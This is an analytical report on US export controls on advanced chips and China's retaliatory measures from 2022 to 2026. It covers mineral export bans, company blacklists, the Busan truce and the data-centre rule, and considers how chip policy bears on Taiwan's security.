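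China had announced the list to stop foreign companies from cutting off Huawei, but first used it in February 2023 against Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon, two American arms makers that had sold weapons to Taiwan. *Weathering the Storm* (Feng 2023) describes the listing as retaliation after the US military shot down an alleged Chinese spy balloon.

### From October 2022 to the mineral licences

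Chinese officials condemned the October 2022 rule as "technological bullying", according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note in an American law journal. When Xi met President Biden in Bali on 14 November, he said that technology wars and cutting supply chains "serve no one's interests". A complaint from Xi carries more weight than a ministry's routine criticism, but the meeting also showed that the rule had not ended direct talks between the leaders, the most important channel between the two governments.

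On 12 December, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), alleging that the controls broke agreements on goods, services, investment and intellectual property. Feng expected little from it, because Washington regards its controls as a national security matter outside the WTO's authority. China had itself lost a WTO case in 2014 over its restrictions on rare earth exports.

China took stronger measures in 2023. By about May, its regulators were slowing or blocking almost every merger involving an American chip company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. Before then, China had prohibited only three of the thousands of deals it had reviewed. China also opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. In May, after announcing that Micron had failed, it blocked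 some government purchases of the company's products. AJOT's *After China's mineral export ban, how else could it respond* says observers widely regard this as one of China's first retaliatory moves in the chip dispute.

Micron was a convenient target because the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix could replace much of what it sold. CSIS estimated that losing the entire Chinese market would cost Micron $3.3 billion in annual sales, but the ban did not cover the whole market. China may have had motives besides retaliation. A ban helped it reduce its reliance on American suppliers, and CSIS suggested that the extra business for Samsung and SK Hynix might encourage South Korea to stay out of the controls.

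On 3 July 2023, China announced that it would require licences to export eight gallium and six germanium products. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* treats this as retaliation for the October 2022 rule, but it came nearly nine months later. The Netherlands and Japan had announced controls in March 2023, and China's licence requirement covered exports to every country, so China may have been responding to those controls as well.

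Accounts differ on how the licences affected exports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) says in one place that they did not stop exports and in another that they sharply reduced them. According to CSIS, China shipped no gallium or germanium metal, processed or unprocessed, directly to the United States in the year before December 2024. These accounts could be consistent if China kept supplying other countries. Some of the metal probably reached American buyers through those countries.

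China announced export licence requirements for graphite on 20 October 2023, three days after BIS expanded its chip controls. MOFCOM had probably drafted the rules in advance and may have waited for an occasion to announce them, since three days is very little time to prepare export rules. Graphite is the largest component of electric car batteries by weight, and China refines nearly all of the world's supply, so the requirements extended the dispute to an industry that the American rule had not targeted.

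Some later steps had no obvious American trigger. In November 2023, China began requiring exporters of rare earths to report every shipment. Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* interpreted this as preparation for restricting those exports. In December, China banned the export of technology for making rare earth magnets. In August 2024, it announced that exporters would need licences for antimony, a metal used in ammunition and night-vision goggles. China's antimony shipments then fell by 97 percent and prices rose by 200 percent. Antimony licensing was one of China's most disruptive measures of the period, and it followed no particular chip rule, which counts against treating the whole sequence as simple tit-for-tat retaliation.

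### The ban of December 2024

On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its new controls, MOFCOM issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). The notice prohibited exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. It also banned, "in principle", exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and tightened checks on graphite. Anyone in any country who passed these Chinese goods on to an American buyer could face legal action. The United States had long applied its own rules to foreign companies in a similar way.

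This was the first Chinese mineral restriction aimed only at the United States. CSIS also calls it the first that directly responded to technology controls, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the 2023 licences as retaliation. In the notice, China gave national security and non-proliferation as its reasons and did not mention any American rule. But a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, complained of American abuse of export controls, according to GZERO Media's *Biden tightens China's access to chips one last time*. Even without that complaint, the one-day gap and the choice of materials used in chipmaking would make a coincidence unlikely.

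That month, China also reopened its approval of an earlier merger by an American chipmaker, on the grounds that US export controls had stopped the company from supplying Chinese customers as it had promised. It put more American companies on the unreliable entity list for arming Taiwan, according to WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series of Measures to Counter US Export Restrictions* (2024). The US controls had thus become a legal problem for an American company, and the listings again brought Taiwan into the dispute.

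### Why the response to October 2022 looked muted

China had the legal power to retaliate in October 2022. Its Export Control Law, adopted two years earlier, allowed countermeasures against any country that abused export controls in a way that harmed China's security or interests. It also had the unreliable entity list and, since June 2021, a law against foreign sanctions. China had economic leverage too, since it dominated the supply of several minerals. In April 2020, Xi had called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China so that it could deter others by threatening to cut off supplies.

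China did lack experience of using these powers against the United States, and perhaps the information to use them precisely. The Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese officials used the 2023 licences to track where minerals went and how controls affected industry. That may explain why they began with licences and later moved to a ban, but not why they waited nine months to require the licences.

Fear of driving away foreign companies and governments explains the delay better. China had shown this fear in 2019, when it reassured foreign firms and left its new list empty. Feng warned in April 2023 that retaliation could bring harsher American sanctions and push US allies to decouple from China. In early 2023, Beijing was trying to persuade the Netherlands and Japan not to join the controls. Its foreign minister, Qin Gang, called his Dutch counterpart on 30 January and his Japanese counterpart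 on 2 February, days after both governments had reached an agreement with Washington. Cutting off minerals then would have weakened his argument that China was the reliable trading partner.

The timing of later measures fits this explanation. China opened the Micron review and obstructed mergers in spring 2023, when the Dutch and Japanese governments were already committed and China had less to gain from restraint. But it still had not restricted rare earths, and CSIS judged that spring that this was because China expected restrictions to do it more harm than good. When China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, other countries rushed to develop new mines.

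CSIS also offers a different explanation, that China had been responding through industrial policy since the ZTE ban. The central government's main chip investment fund began with $21 billion in 2014 and received another $35 billion in 2019, and local governments set up funds worth $25 billion. In July 2020 the government exempted most chip companies from most import duties and corporate profit taxes. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and equipment. One American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to replace American technology was "already an eleven" before October 2022.

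This explains why the rule produced little new industrial policy at first. China reportedly considered a further subsidy plan worth more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion), then paused it in January 2023. Another American official thought the industry could not make good use of more money, though American officials had an interest in this account, since it implied that the controls had prompted little extra Chinese effort. But industrial policy was not a substitute for retaliation. Subsidies reduce the harm from future controls, while retaliation is meant to discourage them, and China went on to penalise Micron and restrict minerals.

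China's response also looked muted because people judged it early. Beijing probably waited mostly because it feared the consequences of retaliating, and years of subsidies and stockpiling made waiting easier.

### Were the responses getting faster and costlier?

The speed of China's responses varied. China raised objections to the Qualcomm deal four days after the ZTE ban in 2018, took months to penalise anyone over the October 2022 rule, and then responded within three days in 2023 and one day in 2024. The fast responses are better evidence of preparation than of anger, because each used something already available. In 2018, China was already reviewing the Qualcomm merger. In 2024, the minerals it restricted already needed export licences, so MOFCOM only had to tell its officials to stop granting them for exports to the United States.

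The trend in costs is less clear. Qualcomm paid $2 billion in 2018 because China did not approve a deal, the largest loss to an American company that can be tied to a single Chinese response in this period. Micron could have lost more, but only under a complete ban. The US Geological Survey estimated that a total ban on gallium and germanium exports could reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, roughly a hundredth of one percent. CSIS called the December 2024 ban "largely symbolic" because the shipments had already stopped. The Carnegie Endowment found the ban's immediate effects modest, although antimony prices rose by 40 percent.

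In testimony to a US congressional commission, Combs (2025) took China's export controls more seriously, calling them "materially impactful" retaliation and warning that China still had significant leverage it had not used. This is compatible with the low economic costs up to 2024, because the banned materials had small markets and China had not yet stopped exporting the rare earth magnets that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. The December ban mattered mainly as evidence that China was now willing to openly cut off supplies to the United States.

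### What the new laws added

China could hurt foreign companies long before it had these laws. It usually did so by blocking imports without announcing a ban, as with Norwegian salmon in 2010 and Philippine bananas in 2012. According to the research firm Kharon, in 2019 China had little to use against American controls beyond customs delays and consumer boycotts. The Diplomat's *Symbolic No More* (2025) dates China's shift towards formal, published penalties to 2019.

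Huawei was an important reason for the shift, but the shift began earlier. Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, traces all of these tools to China's National Security Law of 2015, and MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) cite that law as part of their legal basis. MOFCOM also released a draft Export Control Law in 2017, before the ZTE ban. China would probably have acquired some of these powers without the chip controls, though perhaps more slowly and with less focus on foreign companies that obey American rules.

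The last piece was a regulation on dual-use exports that took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before the mineral ban. According to Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024), it came with a single control list to replace separate lists for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology, the oldest from 2002. The regulation also let MOFCOM act against re-exports through other countries. The mineral ban relied on that power, although the Carnegie Endowment doubted that China could yet enforce it abroad.

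The laws did not by themselves lead China to retaliate. The Export Control Law was already two years old in October 2022, and China took another nine months to restrict gallium. But the laws did let China publish a ban that named one country and threatened foreign intermediaries, which it could not have done through an unofficial slowdown at customs.

Formal rules are also easier to bargain over, because a government can suspend one clause and keep another. In November 2025, China suspended the ban on the four materials for a year and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on exports to American military users remains in force.

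## What happened when controls were tightened and eased in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025 and 2026, China retaliated hardest against US tariffs and against rules that penalised Chinese companies by name or ownership. It mostly responded to new limits on AI chips with protests. Relations improved when the two governments suspended measures together, as they did at Busan in South Korea in October 2025, but hardly changed when the US alone relaxed a chip control.

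### Tariffs, magnets and chips in spring 2025

On 2 April 2025, Trump announced a 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 percent he had added earlier that year. Two days later China announced a matching tariff and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for car motors and weapons. The requirement also covered alloys, compounds and finished magnets, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Within two months, some carmakers had stopped production lines because they could not get magnets.

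The tariff best explains why China used this power when it did. Chip controls did not trigger the move. On 9 April, five days after China's announcement, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. But earlier chip controls may have encouraged China to prepare, as it had made exporters report their rare earth shipments since November 2023.

Both governments kept raising tariffs until mid-April, when the American rate reached 145 percent and the Chinese rate 125 percent. In Geneva on 12 May, they agreed to cut both by 115 percentage points, mostly for ninety days. China also agreed to suspend or remove the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. The next day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US law. MOFCOM accused Washington of undermining the Geneva agreement, and American officials complained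 that China was approving magnet exports too slowly.

In late May, BIS told the leading suppliers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. This time a Chinese restriction had prompted the chip control, rather than the reverse. After talks in London in June, China agreed to resume licensing magnets, and BIS withdrew the software requirement in early July.

Nvidia announced in mid-July that the US government would let it sell the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of the deal over magnets. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Relations still stayed fairly calm that summer, and in August the two governments extended their tariff truce to 10 November. Lower tariffs and resumed magnet shipments probably contributed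 more to the calm than the H20 decision, which Beijing did not treat as a favour.

### The Affiliates Rule

The calm ended in September. On the 12th, BIS added more Chinese organisations to the Entity List, and a day later China opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and temperature. Officials still met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September. On 29 September, BIS put the Affiliates Rule into effect.

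Until then, an Entity List entry covered a company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that listed companies could therefore create new firms to buy what they could not buy themselves, and that BIS had to keep finding those firms and adding them to the list. The new rule automatically covered any firm at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. BIS added their shares together, so the rule covered a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another. Exporters had to establish who owned their customers, and were liable for violations even if they made an honest mistake.

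BIS borrowed the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury Department's financial sanctions, which many exporters already had to follow, so the rule may have seemed routine in Washington. But according to MOFCOM, it imposed new restrictions on thousands of Chinese companies at once.

The effect looks much smaller in BIS's own figures. In a Federal Register notice (2025), it estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. The two numbers are compatible. The number of applications probably understates the lost trade, because a supplier that expects a refusal may drop the customer without applying. A count of affected companies overstates it, because many of them may buy nothing that needs a licence.

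The rule also affected companies outside China. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips used in cars, belonged to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on 30 September, citing concerns about its management, and China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. According to the research firm Trivium China (2025), MOFCOM argued that Dutch court records proved the American rule had already harmed Chinese companies abroad.

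### China's rare earth controls of 9 October

Ten days after the Affiliates Rule, China announced export controls that went well beyond the April licences. The main one, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would need China's permission to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. A $1,000 component with $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium would meet that threshold. The notice also covered sputtering targets, the blocks of metal that chipmakers use to deposit thin films onto silicon.

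Much of the notice follows American export law. The law firm Jones Day (2025) identifies Chinese versions of three US rules:

- The foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with controlled technology.
- The "de minimis" rule, which sets how much controlled content brings a foreign product under the law.
- The 50 percent ownership rule that BIS had just adopted.

China would normally refuse exports to foreign military users and to companies on its control lists, including subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by a listed company. It would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for memory chips with at least 256 layers, and for AI research with possible military uses. The US chip rule of October 2022 had used a similar limit for logic chips.

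The resemblance is strong evidence that US export controls influenced China's measures, but it does not prove that the Affiliates Rule caused them. China probably spent more than ten days preparing the notice, since it included lists of materials, a licensing procedure and a template for companies to declare their rare earth content. MOFCOM said it had notified other countries beforehand and assessed the effect on supply chains. Officials may have added the ownership clause late, or brought forward an announcement they had already planned. In either case, the American rule would explain the timing of the package better than its full contents.

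MOFCOM described the rare earth measures as a normal refinement of China's export controls, justified by the military uses of rare earths, rather than as retaliation. In the same statement, it called China's new port fees on American-linked ships a countermeasure to American port fees. China may have avoided calling the rare earth controls a countermeasure because they applied to every country, and governments in Europe and Asia would have resented being harmed by a dispute with Washington.

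MOFCOM's complaints nevertheless suggest that the new company listings, the Affiliates Rule and the port fees had angered it. It named all three when it accused Washington of introducing a string of restrictions in the 20 days after the Madrid talks. It also mentioned controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but as a long-standing grievance, and its list of recent restrictions included no new limit on the performance of AI chips.

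The distinction between company listings and chip controls is partly artificial, however, because many listed organisations design or make chips, and the Affiliates Rule closed a route they could use to buy foreign equipment. So the events of October show that an export control can provoke a serious response. They are weaker evidence about the performance thresholds that keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, because those thresholds had not changed.

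### From the tariff threat to Busan

On 10 October, Trump threatened export controls on "critical software" and an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He also wrote that China was "becoming very hostile", according to Fortune (2025). MOFCOM replied that China did not want a trade war but was not afraid of one. Until then, each government had presented its own measures as technical adjustments and the other's as aggression.

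The two governments then disagreed about whether China had given warning. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that Washington had learned of the rare earth controls from public sources and that Beijing had put off a phone call. China's commerce ministry replied that it had notified the United States in advance through an official channel for discussing export controls. The newsletter Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"* reports that the ministry also said working-level officials from both countries had met on 13 October. Talks therefore continued, or resumed within days, during the worst trade escalation since April.

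Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October and agreed to suspend most of the measures for a year. White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account. China agreed to:

- suspend the controls of 9 October
- issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers
- suspend its retaliatory tariffs and company listings since 4 March
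- end its investigations of American chip companies
- buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years, and restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl

The United States agreed to cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points, keep another tariff increase on hold, and suspend its port fees and the Affiliates Rule.

The American list contains no relaxation of the countrywide controls on advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment. In the Busan deal, China was willing to resume mineral exports and drop its cases against American chip companies while those controls stayed in force. This suggests that the controls were not its main reason for acting in October, though China may have considered them non-negotiable for the moment and settled for what it could get.

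Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, reduced tariffs and suspended port fees all at once, so the deal doesn't show how much the rule alone influenced China's decision to reciprocate. It does show that pressure worked, since for the second time in 2025 the United States gave up an export control partly to obtain rare earths. That success may have made mineral restrictions more attractive to Beijing, even though the deal reduced tension in the short run.

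The two governments also suspended these measures rather than repealing them. Under the Federal Register notice that suspended it, the Affiliates Rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. China may have eased its April rare earth controls without formally suspending them. The White House described China's general licences as "the de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023, but Pillsbury's account of China's suspensions appears to show none for the April notice. If so, China kept the legal power to stop shipments and agreed only to grant licences generously.

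The truce's expiry date matters for Copeland's argument about expected trade. A temporary truce lowers tariffs and reopens shipments at once, but it gives neither side much reason to expect trade to last. Companies on both sides still had reason to look for other suppliers.

### Selling the H200

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the October 2023 rule's threshold of 4,800 for restricting chips. The H20's is about 2,400, so by this measure the offer was a much larger concession than the one Washington made in July. Washington announced no Chinese concession in return.

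Beijing reacted cautiously. In January 2026, Chinese customs officers were reportedly told not to let the H200 in, although the government later approved purchases by some large companies. Beijing announced no major step in return for the decision, and its ministries kept accusing Washington of abusing export controls.

It is hard to tell whether the H200 decision affected tension. Relations were already calmer than in October because of the truce reached in Busan, so there was less hostility to reduce. Both governments kept to the truce in the following months, but they had a strong interest in doing so whether or not Nvidia could sell this chip. The US had blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect another reversal. They also may not have seen the sales as a gesture of goodwill, since the sales earned money for the US government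 and kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

Governments negotiate joint suspensions when they already want calmer relations, so some of the improvement after Busan probably came from that wish. The contrast between Busan and the H200 decision therefore does not prove that easing works only as part of a bargain. Still, China responded to Busan with steps it could easily have withheld, such as suspending tariffs and its October controls, and nothing comparable followed the H200 decision.

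### Retaliation during the truce

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and reaffirmed the truce. Both governments kept introducing restrictions afterwards, so the rest of 2026 is useful for comparing China's reactions to different kinds of American action.

| Date of China's response in 2026 | American step | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Commerce Department moves to close chip-control loopholes | Protested |
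| 22 June | Pentagon labels leading Chinese technology firms as linked to the military | Restricted exports to 10 US firms and barred 46 from government procurement |
| 5 August | Communications and homeland security agencies restrict Chinese companies | Tightened drone exports, penalised six US entities, suspended some factory inspections and began a review of imported printers and copiers |
| 17 November | Commerce Department restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Protested and threatened countermeasures |
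| 1 December | US agencies warn businesses about new Chinese laws | Protested |

The two June cases are the most comparable. On 4 June, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yongqian answered a question about the chip loopholes by accusing Washington of disrupting global chip supply chains and urging it to correct its practices, but made no threat, according to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

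Less than three weeks later, China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten US firms, part of what China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026) called a "sweeping set of countermeasures". The firms included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which the United States was relying on to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. The ban also applied to anyone in the world who passed on such goods from China to the firms. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*, reports that China was retaliating for the Pentagon's list and describes the measures as among the most significant escalations since Busan. A MOFCOM spokesperson blamed "malicious actions" by the US government.

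Several differences between the two American steps could explain this. Naming prominent companies as partners of China's military damages their reputations with investors and customers everywhere, while closing a loophole reminds Chinese companies of a ban they already knew about. China can also respond to a company list with a list of its own, but it has no obvious equivalent to a ban on advanced AI chips, because American companies do not depend on Chinese ones for them. China may also have been acting on accumulated grievances over chips when it responded to the Pentagon, in which case the published trigger would be only part of the reason.

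China's August measures matched the American restrictions even more closely. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), MOFCOM complained that the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, had repeatedly acted against Chinese phone operators, testing laboratories, drones, routers and undersea cables since Busan. China responded by reviewing drone exports to the United States case by case and stopping American certification agencies from doing follow-up factory inspections for China's product-safety scheme. It also barred six US entities from dealing with anyone in China, for helping to enforce American sanctions over Xinjiang.

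Neither the American measures nor China's responses centred on AI chips. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that MOFCOM called its countermeasures restrained and warned that it would add more if Washington introduced further restrictions. Calling them restrained is self-serving, but it fits the fact that China, unlike in October 2025, did not restrict rare earth exports to the whole world.

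The truce did not prevent retaliation in these two rounds, but it remained in place. On 23 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng that the Busan arrangement would run until 10 January 2027 instead of expiring in November. Bessent said the two sides were considering "a bigger deal", and that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

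Xi then visited Washington. The governments agreed to discuss matching tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and to set up a working group on agriculture. They also reached a deal on American coal for 2027 and 2028 and planned a channel for communicating about AI risks. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that China welcomed the extension of the trade truce as a source of stability. On 9 November, China announced that it would keep its own trade measures suspended for another two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) describes both governments as formalising the extension before the leaders' next meeting.

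A two-month extension is a modest achievement after a year of talks. It kept the governments from returning to the tariffs and mineral controls of October 2025, but left each with a deadline it could use to pressure the other.

### The data-centre rule and the Shenzhen summit

BIS issued its next major chip rule on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from foreign data centres with chips they could not legally import. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

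Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several of them. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The agency made it harder for factories to show that chips designed by certain foreign companies fall outside the controls.

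Domestic politics may explain the timing, which could otherwise look like a deliberate provocation. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press) that the House had already passed a bill to control remote access and that senators were considering tougher laws. Morrison Foerster notes that people also expected Congress to scrutinise the administration's handling of chip smuggling. The administration may have wanted to act before Congress did, and either overlooked the summit or judged that the move would not derail it.

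Beijing protested on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM went a little further, saying China would take countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. This was a clearer threat than MOFCOM had made over chip loopholes in June, but MOFCOM named no target or deadline, and Beijing could decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

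Two days later, the summit went ahead in a friendly atmosphere. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xi called relations generally stable. Trump said that the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in charge. The Board of Trade that the leaders had agreed in May to create had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

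Measured by cancelled talks, the rule caused no visible tension. But the leaders may have set the chip dispute aside. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or export controls, and that results on farm trade could build trust. A warm meeting can therefore show that both leaders value the relationship even if they have not settled the dispute. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip controls among the main threats to the improvement in relations, along with an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington.

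This was at least the third time in eighteen months that Washington had tightened technology controls close to important talks. BIS had warned companies about Huawei's chips a day after the Geneva agreement and issued the Affiliates Rule two weeks after the Madrid talks. Trivium China concluded in October 2025 that Beijing wanted "a full pause on all hostilities" while talks continued, not just a pause in tariff increases. Beijing's restraint in November 2026 suggests it can accept less when it has enough to gain. By then it had a truce worth preserving and was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting at which Trump and Xi met.

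China does not appear to have carried out its threat by early December. On 1 December, MOFCOM objected to a US government advisory that warned businesses about new Chinese laws. The ministry described export controls as part of a long American campaign of "malicious suppression", according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), but announced no penalty. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters only that China's position on American chip controls was consistent, according to the business outlet Yicai's *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026).

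Less than three weeks is too short to conclude that China will not retaliate. China penalised Micron about seven months after the October 2022 rule, and in August 2026 it responded to American restrictions that had accumulated since Busan. It also has practical reasons to wait. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the truce runs until 10 January. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so the rule may not cut off many existing customers until mid-February 2027, five weeks after the truce is due to expire.

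## Have the chip disputes affected Taiwan or talks on AI risk?

China could respond to chip controls with military action against Taiwan, which would be more serious than mineral bans and company blacklists. Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims, and it is home to TSMC's main factories. A war there could draw in the United States. So far, no public evidence links a Chinese military move to a chip control. When China has broken off security talks with Washington, it has most often blamed American support for Taiwan. The two governments have also discussed AI risk within days of new chip controls.

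### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book for the argument that Taiwan's chip industry helps protect it from attack. China buys chips from Taiwan, and a war would probably destroy or close the factories that make them, so China has an economic reason to leave the island alone. The United States needs the same factories, which makes it more likely to defend Taiwan, and China has to take that into account.

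According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, Taiwanese companies had 68 percent of the chip manufacturing market in about 2023, and TSMC alone produced around 90 percent of the most advanced chips. China reportedly met about 16 percent of its own chip needs, against a goal of 70 percent by 2025, and still imported more than $400 billion worth of chips.

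Some people have drawn the opposite conclusion from these figures, that China might invade to take the factories. CFR rejects this because the factories need a steady supply of American and allied equipment and technology. An invasion would presumably end that supply, leaving China unable to run the factories.

### How chip controls could weaken the shield

Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese attack only if war would deprive China of something it has in peacetime. Since the October 2022 US export rule, Chinese companies have been unable to buy TSMC's best AI chips, so they would not lose those chips in a war.

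This weakens the shield less than it might seem, because the controls cover a narrow range of products. Chinese customers still provided about a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and Chinese factories put Taiwanese chips into phones, cars and appliances. A war would end that trade too. The shield will weaken further as Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones, a shift that American controls have encouraged but did not start.

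A more worrying argument is that China might attack to stop other countries from getting the chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) point out in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that American AI companies rely on chips from Taiwan that their Chinese rivals cannot legally buy. Closing the factories would therefore set back American AI more than Chinese AI. A blockade or a few missiles could be enough to do this. CFR's point that China could not run the factories does not answer this argument, because China would not need to capture a working factory.

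The incentive would also be temporary. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in early 2025 and has committed more than $100 billion to expanding there. But chips from Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it unlikely that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. An attack would do the most damage to American AI before then, so a Chinese government that wanted to do that damage would have a reason to act early. They point out that the same period includes 2027, the year by which Xi has told China's armed forces to be ready to invade, and the 2028 elections in Taiwan and the United States.

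This could lead to war only if Chinese leaders believed that AI was about to give the United States a decisive advantage and that they could not catch up by other means. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that Xi believes the first of these. They present the incentive as a possibility and quote no Chinese official who has proposed acting on it.

The plan would also work slowly, because closing TSMC would stop the supply of new chips but leave American companies with the millions already in their data centres. If Chinese leaders thought the decisive moment was a year or two away, an attack might come too late to change the outcome, and China would still suffer the full losses of a war.

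### Does dependence keep the peace?

Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argues that China's continued dependence on foreign chips helps deter war. On this view, China would have less to lose by attacking Taiwan if it could make its own advanced chips.

If Pottinger is right, the effect of a control depends on what it restricts. Limits on chipmaking machines slow down Chinese factories and so keep China buying from Taiwan for longer, but limits on finished chips stop some of those purchases immediately and give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for their own products. The United States has imposed both since 2022, so one part of its policy prolongs China's reliance on Taiwan while the other reduces it. Copeland's advice, to restrict the machines but assure China of a supply of Taiwanese chips, would avoid this contradiction.

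Selling the H200, which TSMC manufactures, ought to increase China's dependence, but Beijing has not been keen to buy. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to order up to 75,000 of the chips each, and by July 2026 an American trade official said that very few had shipped (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chip industry but was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

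MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, attributes China's reluctance to its authorities' view that relying on American chips is a weakness Washington could exploit at any time. They would rather use worse chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. If so, Pottinger's form of deterrence may no longer be fully available, because after its bans and reversals Washington cannot easily convince Beijing that the supply will last.

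### Sovereignty, military balance and American intervention

Most specialists think chips are a secondary consideration for Beijing. China wanted to control Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry. CFR accepts that chips raise the economic cost of an attack, but expects China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who argue that there is a new danger, agree that politics will matter most. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on eventually bringing Taiwan under its rule.

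In their account, peace held for decades because Beijing thought that the US military might defend Taiwan and that the Taiwanese might one day accept a political settlement. Both prospects have become less certain, mostly for reasons unrelated to export controls. Taiwanese voters increasingly reject unification, China's armed forces have grown much stronger, and political dysfunction in Washington has raised doubts about whether Americans would fight. But Xi has reasons to wait, including a fragile economy and corruption scandals in an army with little recent combat experience.

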